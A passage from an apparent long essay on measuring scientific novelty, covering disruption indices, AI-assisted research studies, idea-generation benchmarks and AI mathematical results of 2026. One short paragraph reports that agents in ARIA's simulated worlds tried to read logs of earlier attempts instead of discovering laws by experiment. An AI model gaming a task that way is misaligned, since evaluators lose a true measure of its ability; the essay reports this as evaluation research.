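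Journal surprise and keyword surprise were almost uncorrelated, and prizes were associated mainly with keyword surprise. Nobel-winning papers had high keyword surprise but lower-than-average journal surprise. A paper by Altschul and colleagues on software for searching protein and DNA databases had the opposite pattern, in the 97th percentile for journal surprise but only the 15th for keyword surprise. It became one of the 15 most cited articles of all time because biologists everywhere used the software.

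This approach has more difficulty with new concepts because its keywords come from lists that experts maintain. Until someone adds a keyword for a new concept, the model can represent only the older concepts around it. Tools that suggest research topics have the same difficulty. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a system whose list includes only concepts that occur at least nine times, and warns that such methods may miss promising concepts that are just emerging.

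### The disruption index

Another way to look for transformations is to ignore what a paper was made from and ask what happened to its predecessors. If a work really replaced older ideas, later authors should cite it without citing what it cited. The disruption index, also called the CD index, puts this into a formula:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The index ranges from −1, when all the counted papers cite both the work and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the work.

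The *c* term can change the score even if opinions of the work stay the same. If the references include a popular methods paper, and 320 later papers rather than 20 cite only the references, D falls to 40/400, or 0.1.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) gives disruption scores for individual papers, based on citations from the five years after publication. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, which seems right, since it displaced Linus Pauling's rival model. Kohn and Sham's method for calculating the structure of electrons, which also won a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22, because it built on established theorems that people went on citing. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on RNA viruses scores −0.55. That is harder to accept as a measure of novelty, because Baltimore had found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and many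 biologists had assumed that genetic information did not flow in that direction. The discovery changed a shared assumption without making the earlier papers on these viruses irrelevant.

High scores can mislead as well. An author who renames an old idea, or fails to cite the people who had it first, may get citations that should have gone to the earlier work. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who concluded that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that don't engage with each other's work. The index therefore measures displacement in the citation record, which overlaps with transformational novelty but is not the same.

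### The dispute over whether disruption has declined

Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010, and repeated the analysis on other databases. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. They found a similar fall in patents. The wording of titles also changed, from verbs such as "produce" and "determine" towards "improve" and "enhance". But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant while the total grew enormously.

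If that is correct, it should interest forecasters more than the falling average, because it would mean that far more research did not bring more breaks with the past. A large increase in AI-written research might not either. But the finding depends on the index, and critics have found a serious problem with the data behind it.

The problem arises with papers for which a database lists no references. For these, *b* and *c* must both be zero, so a single later citation gives a score of a/a = 1, the maximum. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score in the original analysis. A bug in plotting software had left them out of the charts of the score distribution. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed as having no references,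 and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. (The papers came from SciSciNet, a free substitute for the database that Park and colleagues had mainly used.) Entries with no listed references became rarer over time, which lowered the average score. When they removed all papers and patents with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

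Park, Leahey and Funk defended their original finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They excluded papers without references from the critics' own dataset and still found that average disruptiveness dropped by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also showed that a fifth of the dataset's entries that they could match to another database were not research. The dataset included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references. Of the 100 papers the critics had opened, 48 were also in the original study's database, and 45 of those had their references recorded properly, so the 93% error rate does not apply to the original study.

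Nature published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critique had a milder title, which appears in Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026). VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, still says that almost all of the reported decline disappears.

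I think Park and colleagues are right that some decline remains, but it is much smaller than the widely reported one. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, the score fell by 0.082, whereas the unadjusted averages had fallen by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. The model also controls for changes in citation habits, so missing references do not explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues correctly point out that 0.082 is still about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but that may equally reflect how weakly the index separates Nobel-winning papers from others.

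Even without errors in the database, the average disruption score should fall as the literature grows, because there is more to cite. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes work on this "citation inflation" by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

Against this, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Its team includes the three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper, and many of the studies share databases or versions of the same index, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests. Some use no citations and find declines among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. I'm not sure how much these add, since the earliest phones in a dataset, for example, have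 few predecessors to resemble and ought to look disruptive. Some young fields are exceptions, and one of the studies found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

Even if a decline in disruption were well established, forecasters could infer little from it about how much transformation research needs. A field might produce fewer breaks with earlier work because it needs fewer, or because it badly needs them and researchers can't find them.

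### When scientists use AI

The same kinds of records can show what happens to research when people use AI. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., Nature, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to detect AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

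Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. To measure the range of subjects, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The focus seemed to narrow mainly because scientists used AI most where data were plentiful.

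The study doesn't show that AI can only explore existing fields, because people chose the questions and used AI as a tool. The tools were mostly older ones such as image classifiers, not language models that propose ideas. The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and doesn't establish that science as a whole became narrower. A narrow set of topics may also contain new concepts that a broad one lacks. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully identify cause and effect and that they miss AI use that papers don't mention. They also left out computer science and mathematics, two of the fields that matter most to forecasts of automated research.

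The study gives some reason to expect AI-assisted research to concentrate where data are plentiful, as long as researchers get papers and citations for working there. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is an exception. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures, so in this case AI moved scientists towards less-studied subjects.

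Studies that measure novelty itself address the question more directly. In *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, Chen, Ho and colleagues applied both of the main measures to 93 million papers from 2000 to 2021, comparing AI-related papers with others in the same fields. On unusual combinations of references, the AI-related papers scored 0.69 standard deviations higher at the median and 0.76 higher at the 90th percentile. On disruption, they scored 0.40 higher at the median but had no advantage at the 90th percentile. A sceptic would predict this pattern of more recombination at both points but no increase in the largest breaks. However, AI methods are new to the reference lists of most fields, so a paper that uses them will have unusual references almost automatically.

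*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI adoption was associated with more recombinant novelty and more "object novelty", and the paper suggests that research "transforms the conceptual grammar" of a field when it adapts AI closely to it. That is a lot to infer from publication records, and the paper acknowledges that its measures of creativity are indirect.

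### Using the base rate

The scientific record is good evidence about rare combinations, because researchers can define them in advance, count them in millions of documents and check whether they predict later success. New concepts are much harder to count, because the measures either describe a work with existing labels or rely on years of later citations, which may reflect something else. Some researchers treat the two separately for this reason. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* uses "originality" only for the first appearance of a concept, theory or method, and leaves it out of an analysis that tests only recombination.

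Recombination probably accounts for the great majority of human inventions by number, but a research programme may still need new components. Suppose a programme has 100 steps, and each has an independent 2% chance of needing a new component, the upper figure from the patent codes. The chance that at least one step needs a new component is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With the lower figure of 0.15%, it is about 14%. Neither result is a forecast, because patents are not steps in a research programme and real steps are not independent. But both are consistent with a record in which at least 98% of inventions introduce no new component, and they would lead to very different views of how likely a novelty bottleneck is.

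## Testing the research ideas that models generate

Patents and citations show what people did with old ideas. To learn what AI models can do, researchers have to set them tasks and control the information they are given. Most of these tests are about combination, which is the easiest kind of novelty to test because researchers can choose two things that nobody has connected and ask the model to connect them.

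### Connecting unrelated things

KOMBINE, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) from October 2026, tests research ideas generated by AI models on a large scale. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues first reported a quite different experiment in *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), then replaced it with KOMBINE a year later.

For KOMBINE, they drew pairs of well-known entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave 35 language models three tasks:

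- **Association:** link the two entities through a chain of true statements.
- **Analogy:** find two chains with the same relations, one starting from each entity, then carry something across from one side to invent a concept on the other.
- **Blending:** name an abstract structure that both entities share, then invent a concept that inherits from both. One example is a "market colony" that "evolves its exchange protocols".

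A chain with one false link counts as useless. An answer counts as original if the things it adds are far in meaning from the closest things that any model added for the same pair.

The models, which included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blending than on the other two tasks, mainly because they had trouble finding an abstraction that fitted both entities. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that blending is harder because it needs a new description that covers both entities, while an analogy describes one using structure that the other already has.

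This result is the most relevant to transformation, because group theory also began as one description that covered many separate cases. But it shows only that the models are worse at abstraction, not that they can't do it. People also found blends harder than analogies.

About one in five of the invented concepts had properties that another model had also invented. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and for blends than for analogies. Forecasters should therefore not count a million AI researchers as a million independent attempts.

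The 75 people in the study scored below nearly every model on all three tasks. This is weak evidence about researchers, because Schapiro and colleagues recruited the participants online, did not look for scientists, and gave skipped items a score of zero. Language models also judged the answers, and even when all three judges on the panel agreed, they matched human judgement only 75% of the time. Participants tended to connect everyday objects through movement and cause, whereas the models named people and places and connected them through authorship and study.

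KOMBINE can detect only combinatorial novelty. Its two random entities don't belong to a field whose rules an answer could break, so a perfect score would be compatible with any view about transformational novelty.

The experiment from 2025 was more artificial. Schapiro and colleagues built a network of concepts joined by links, labelled each link with a letter, and trained models from scratch on the network. A test question gave a start, an end, some labels that the path between them had to use and some that it had to avoid. The novelty of an answer was

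N = αₕh + αᵣS

where h is the number of links in the path, S is the average of −log(frequency) over its labels, so that rare labels count for more, and the two α's are weights. An answer that broke any condition had a usefulness of zero. Otherwise its usefulness rose with the number of conditions. The creativity score was the average of novelty times usefulness.

Larger models scored higher. With more conditions, however, the models usually failed by breaking one of them rather than by giving a dull answer. This trade-off between novelty and usefulness persisted in larger models, and Schapiro and colleagues thought it cast doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

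That is a lot to conclude from this set-up. The models had to answer from memory, which researchers rarely do. Some of the trade-off may also come from the scoring, since a longer path counts as more novel but has more chances to hit a forbidden label. If a path took its labels at random from 26 equally common letters, one of them forbidden, then a path of 3 links would avoid it 89% of the time and a path of 10 links only 68%. (Required labels work the other way, because a longer path is more likely to include them.)

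*CreativeBench* tests combination and exploration separately in programming, where running the code shows whether it works. Larger models were significantly better at combination, but greater size brought diminishing returns in exploration. The argument about forecasting usually groups the two, and this result is a reason to separate them. A model could become excellent at joining methods from different fields while improving slowly at the search within one field that Boden thought made up most of science.

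### Research ideas on paper and in practice

None of these tasks involves proposing a research idea. The best-known experiment that did is dated because it used a model from 2024, but its design is still good. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a new idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics in the same format. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing which were written by people and which by the AI system.

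The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, though the difference was too small to be sure of. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since most of the writers came up with theirs for the study. The system generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

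In 2025, the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who each spent more than a hundred hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

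The follow-up shows how much a reviewer misses when reading a proposal. Schapiro and colleagues list impracticality, unrealistic assumptions and missing comparisons, which are needed to show whether a method works, among the typical faults of AI-written ideas. A reader can overlook all of these, but anyone who has to run the experiment will notice them. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to studies that rate ideas only on paper, even when the results are favourable.

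Reviewers may also think an idea is new because they haven't read the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement, and the original authors confirmed the matches. In Boden's terms, these ideas were not historically new, even as combinations.

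These studies could not have provided much evidence about transformational novelty. Reviewers' novelty scores don't separate surprising combinations from new concepts, and the topics, such as better ways of prompting a model, involved improvements within an existing field.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Someone who has 200 distinct ideas still has to choose which to pursue. *TastyBench* is an early attempt to measure this part of research taste. It divides taste into "strategic" taste (picking problems and noticing which anomalies deserve attention) and "tactical" taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results), but tests only the choice of problem.

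The developers began with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and narrowed them to 38 that proposed new algorithms. They ranked the 38 by how fast each gathered citations over its first 15 months. They then gave a model the papers' core ideas in pairs, without results, and had it choose the more promising idea in each pair. They used these choices to work out the model's ranking and compared it with the citation ranking.

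Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when prompted to predict only citations. Longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given the papers' full introductions and methods, but those sections often contain hints about the results.

The developers concluded only that the models did not have superhuman taste. They had no human scores for comparison, so expert researchers might do just as badly. All 38 papers also described something that had worked well enough to publish, whereas much of good taste consists of avoiding experiments that fail. A ranking by early citations would also miss most transformational ideas, such as Lobachevsky's geometry, which would have ranked near the bottom after 15 months.

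In a much larger test, released in May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* describes how they turned these results into questions for six models, focusing mainly on results that came out after a model's training data ended. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, and when it would appear. They also had to describe how they would try to achieve it themselves.

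The models were good at recognising methods. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four 79% of the time and the weakest model 43%, while guessing would give 25%. All six models were close to the 50% that guessing would give when predicting whether an advance would happen. They also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by a median of six and a half months and the older GPT-4o by 26 months.

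One of the published examples suggests that the yes-or-no result is less of a failure of judgement than it looks. The question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by that date, but researchers had reported it. The model's reasoning was still sound for anyone who didn't know that the question was based on a published paper, because nearly every finding described in that much detail is improbable in advance.

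Another reason to doubt what the yes-or-no questions measure is that GPT-5.4 scored only about one percentage point higher on results from before its training cutoff, many of which it could have read about, than on later ones. If reading the literature barely helps a model answer the questions, a low score on later results is poor evidence that it lacks foresight.

The open questions, which required a model to propose its own method, are more informative. GPT-5.4's answers were reasonably feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the researchers did. An idea with a low resemblance score may still be a good approach that nobody has tried. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the novelty score rose from 2.4 to 4.9 while feasibility hardly changed. These scores are rough because a language model gave them, but they are a reason not to assume that later models will show the trade-off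 between novelty and usefulness seen in 2025, or produce ideas as infeasible as those of 2024.

Wu and colleagues' questions mix every kind of novelty. Most of the results are presumably high-quality normal science, so a model could score well without predicting any conceptual change.

### Changing the assumptions of a problem

Tests of transformation need rules that a model can change. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's transformational prompting procedure provides such rules on a small scale. It keeps a change to an assumption only if the original task and its main difficulty stay the same.

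The procedure did worse than exploration on scientific hypotheses, but it did best on two design problems with few constraints and a clear goal. One was the one-lane bridge, and the other asked for an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand without cutting off critical uses. Here Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani generated answers with GPT-4o, and ten doctoral students and another language model judged them. Each method produced only ten answers per problem, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

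Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's analysis of the failures is more useful than their ranking. The model often found a meaningful change of assumptions but failed to carry its consequences into the final hypothesis. When they made it reason through those consequences explicitly, the results improved substantially. If the same holds for harder problems, models have less trouble proposing new rules than working out what follows from them, and they have improved quickly at that kind of long deduction.

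The changes were small, though. Dropping an assumption about how traffic takes turns on a bridge doesn't alter the concepts of traffic engineering. This kind of test shows whether a model can question the terms of a task, which is necessary for transforming a field but far from sufficient.

ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, puts AI agents into simulated worlds whose laws they have to discover. Its researchers found that the agents would use any source of information within reach. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of working out the laws by experiment.

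Historical discoveries would make more realistic tests, but current models have been trained on text that reveals how they turned out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. Researchers showed a language model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) two competing accounts of some evidence. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein did when he kept Lorentz's equations but gave up the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers ran the test with the real names, with the names replaced, and with both the names and the statistics removed.

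| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names and statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model kept its perfect score on relativity because the formula makes the episode recognizable even with its symbols renamed. Excluding that episode, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials with the names replaced.

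Memory of history can't be the whole explanation, however, because the model also did well on the two invented episodes when it had the names. Meaningful names evidently help with the reasoning, so a test that removes them takes away more than the chance to recall the answer. The model is also small, and picking out a reinterpretation is easier than producing one.

### Training a model on the past

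A cleaner solution is to build a model that has never read about the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He believes a system that could do this would have human-level general intelligence.

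This is the most direct test of transformation that anyone has suggested, because general relativity replaced the idea of gravity as a force with the curvature of space and time. Several teams have since tried versions of it. Zhang (2026) summarised a *Nature* report on them in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"). The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

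The model once generated the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the concept of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. According to Zhang, it usually imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. The one good sentence is hard to interpret because someone who already knew the answer had to pick it out from many bad ones.

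*Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, which Nick Levine and his colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that, to keep out later knowledge, the team used old-fashioned software to read the scanned pages, because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into historical text. Zhang reports that the model could still sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later text can get in when library records give the wrong date or a new edition of an old book has a modern introduction.

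*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check whether text from after a model's cut-off has leaked into its training data, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can supply details of events from after its cut-off, later text has probably leaked in. The check also measures how badly the model predicts descriptions of the events. For historical models, this error begins to rise around the cut-off, as expected if the model hasn't seen later text. But the check covers only well-known events, so a single stray paragraph about curved space could invalidate a test of whether a model can derive relativity without affecting the average error.

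Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work reliably, according to *Time Machine Experiments*, particularly when the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question. A physicist who knows that general relativity succeeded can't avoid using that knowledge when judging which puzzles of 1911 were worth pursuing, and the same is true of a model trained on physicists' books.

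The results so far provide little evidence about the best models of December 2026. In April 2026, Levine and his colleagues were still working towards a historical model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Failure at that level was to be expected even if language models can transform a field, and nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity.

A success would be far more informative, but how informative would depend on the model's cut-off date. Einstein published the central idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces half a century earlier. The training data for a model with a 1911 cut-off could include both, so it would already contain some of the transformation, though the model would still have to combine the two and find the right equations.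 A 1900 cut-off would make the test much harder and leave less text to train on. Researchers could learn more by varying the cut-off for several discoveries and recording the earliest one at which a model can make each discovery.

### Whether training favours recombination

If current models do mostly recombine existing ideas, their training may be one reason. A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text, which rewards it for continuing as people usually do. Developers then train it further on answers that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts. At every stage the standard for a good answer already exists, and the model gets no reward for replacing it. Shahhosseini and colleagues suggest that predicting text one token at a time, or the models' architecture, may structurally limit their creativity in science.

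In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim about the same limit (Zahavy, 2026). He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case; induction, which draws a rule from many cases and their results; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them. That leaves abduction, which he calls the "jump". Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them, but he considers it "structurally incapable" of forming them. He thinks AI would need a model of the physical world to do that.

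One experiment fits his view. Zhang describes how Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned to predict the orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each system. Evidently it didn't need the one concept that unifies the cases to predict them successfully. However, this model learned from orbits alone, while language models are also trained on thousands of accounts of how scientists found unifying laws.

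The reply to the argument is that a training objective doesn't determine what a model can do. Predicting a text well may require some grasp of the thinking that produced it, and some training texts were written by people who were inventing new concepts. Zahavy shows that general relativity needed abduction, but not that a system trained on text can't perform it. The models in these tests do propose explanations, though often poor ones.

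Developers can also change the training objective. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues gave models simple puzzles that called for new combinations, and found that training them to predict several tokens ahead made their answers more original. But Shahhosseini and colleagues report that methods that reward a model for novel or varied answers have often worked well for stories but poorly in science, where an idea must also fit the facts.

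The remaining argument is about how often unusual answers appear. Training makes them rare, and in similar ways each time. Suppose that one distinct idea in 100,000 contains a useful new concept. A set of 4,000 distinct ideas would then have about a 4% chance of including one. If only 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, as in the 2024 experiment, the chance would be 0.2%. More computing power helps only to the extent that it produces more variety, and KOMBINE's results suggest that using several different models would not fully solve the problem.

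Somebody also has to recognise the useful concept among the other 99,999 ideas. Where a verifier exists, training and searching against it avoids this problem, and general relativity is a better case for this approach than Zahavy's argument suggests. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's theory gave the right amount. The data needed to check the new axioms were therefore available in 1911, just as the chemical data were for benzene. But a machine searching among possible axioms would have had to calculate Mercury's orbit from each set before comparing it with the observations, and that calculation depended on equations that Einstein needed years to find.

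## Classifying the mathematical results produced by AI

New mathematical ideas are usually easier to check than new theories of gravity. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. AI models can use Lean to check their proofs, and in 2026 they solved problems that had been open for decades. These results also avoid the main weakness of tests based on historical discoveries, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

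Lean doesn't show what kind of novelty a proof has, so somebody has to read the proof to find out. One can define Galois's groups in Lean from the same axioms used for a routine calculation, so a proof that introduces an important concept passes in the same way as one that introduces none.

### From scored search to the Erdős problems

The earlier systems, such as FunSearch, looked for objects that a program could score. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, works similarly. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix calculation used by its Gemini models by 23%. People chose the goal and defined the score for both systems, so a new concept could only have appeared as a means to a better score.

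Language models then moved on to problems with no score, only a statement to prove or refute. Many of these came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one that ChatGPT solved for an amateur. The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply there, which is a very clear example of combinatorial novelty. Its write-up was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also solved nine problems posed by Erdős.

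### The unit distance conjecture

One Erdős problem was much more important than most. It concerns the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n.

A square grid shows why this seemed plausible. In a grid with spacing 1, any point far from the edge has 32 others at squared distance 1105, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in 32 ways, counting signs and order. The grid can be shrunk so that this distance becomes 1. Each pair involves two points, so a very large grid has about 16 unit-distance pairs per point. Multiplying 1105 by another suitable prime doubles this number, but the grid must then be much larger for the edges not to matter. The number of pairs per point therefore grows extremely slowly as the grid gets larger, and Erdős thought that no arrangement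 could have many more such pairs per point.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do, with a count that exceeds n raised to some fixed power greater than 1 for arbitrarily large n. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The model used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. *A Discovery by Accident?* argues that every technique in the proof already existed, and that the model's only original contribution was to combine them, using number systems of a degree that nobody had tried for this purpose.

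Mathematicians apparently missed the counterexample because few wanted to refute a conjecture they believed. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that even those few would probably not have followed such a tedious route, which involves building a high-dimensional shape, without some hint that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper OpenAI requested, said that AI systems can try all the known methods and play "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people. Several experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer mathematically. Such a proof would have had to explain why every possible arrangement fails, whereas a single counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture.

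People understood the argument well enough to improve the result substantially within weeks, so the result already had some influence on later work even though it introduced no new concept.

### Other counterexamples

Several of the year's other famous results were also unexpected constructions. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. Mathematicians had widely believed this (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude found a counterexample in three or more dimensions, though it does not settle the two-dimensional case. The counterexample can be stated using only concepts already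 in the conjecture.

OpenAI's Astra model constructed a group that is not "sofic". A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long been able to define a non-sofic group but didn't know whether one existed. The first known member of a class is more valuable than the hundredth, but the class was not new. METR's note adds that the corresponding question for "hyperlinear" groups, which are defined with matrices instead of permutations, is still open.

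Another object found by AI had been hard to find partly because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The obstacle here was a false belief rather than a missing concept. The mathematician Engel expects others to generalise the construction into a "little bit of a zoo". If they do, they may need new concepts to organise these objects, and it will be hard to say how much credit for those concepts belongs to the original discovery.

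### Two thirds of the zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how the prime numbers are distributed. The ones that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip.

METR's note includes "Anthropic's Riemann result" among discoveries that people made with generic prompts. The note appeared in August 2026, three months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so it refers to an earlier result described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous best figure was 41.6%.

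Claude's argument combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with existing work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, who had shown how to use some techniques from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude set up a space of functions in which zeros on the critical line give positive directions and zeros off it give negative ones, then used an inequality to bound the number of directions.

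The simplest inequality of this type is that if some numbers have a positive sum, at least (sum)² / (sum of squares) of them must be positive. For example, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and −1 add up to 5, and their squares add up to 15. Since 25/15 is about 1.7, at least two of the numbers must be positive, and in fact three are. In the same way, one can prove that many zeros are on the line without finding any of them. Anthropic thinks the decisive step was, in a sense, having the courage to treat the whole space at once, with positive and negative directions together.

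Claude first tried 650 ideas in its search, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, and 30 tried to develop new ideas but failed. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. However, METR warns in its note that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that people put into choosing problems, training the model and verifying its answers. In this case, the experts who examined the paper included Dan Goldston, whose work Claude had used.

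Number theorists took the result seriously. Three weeks after the announcement, Lamzouri presented it in a special talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. But Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind it to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

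### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the October release

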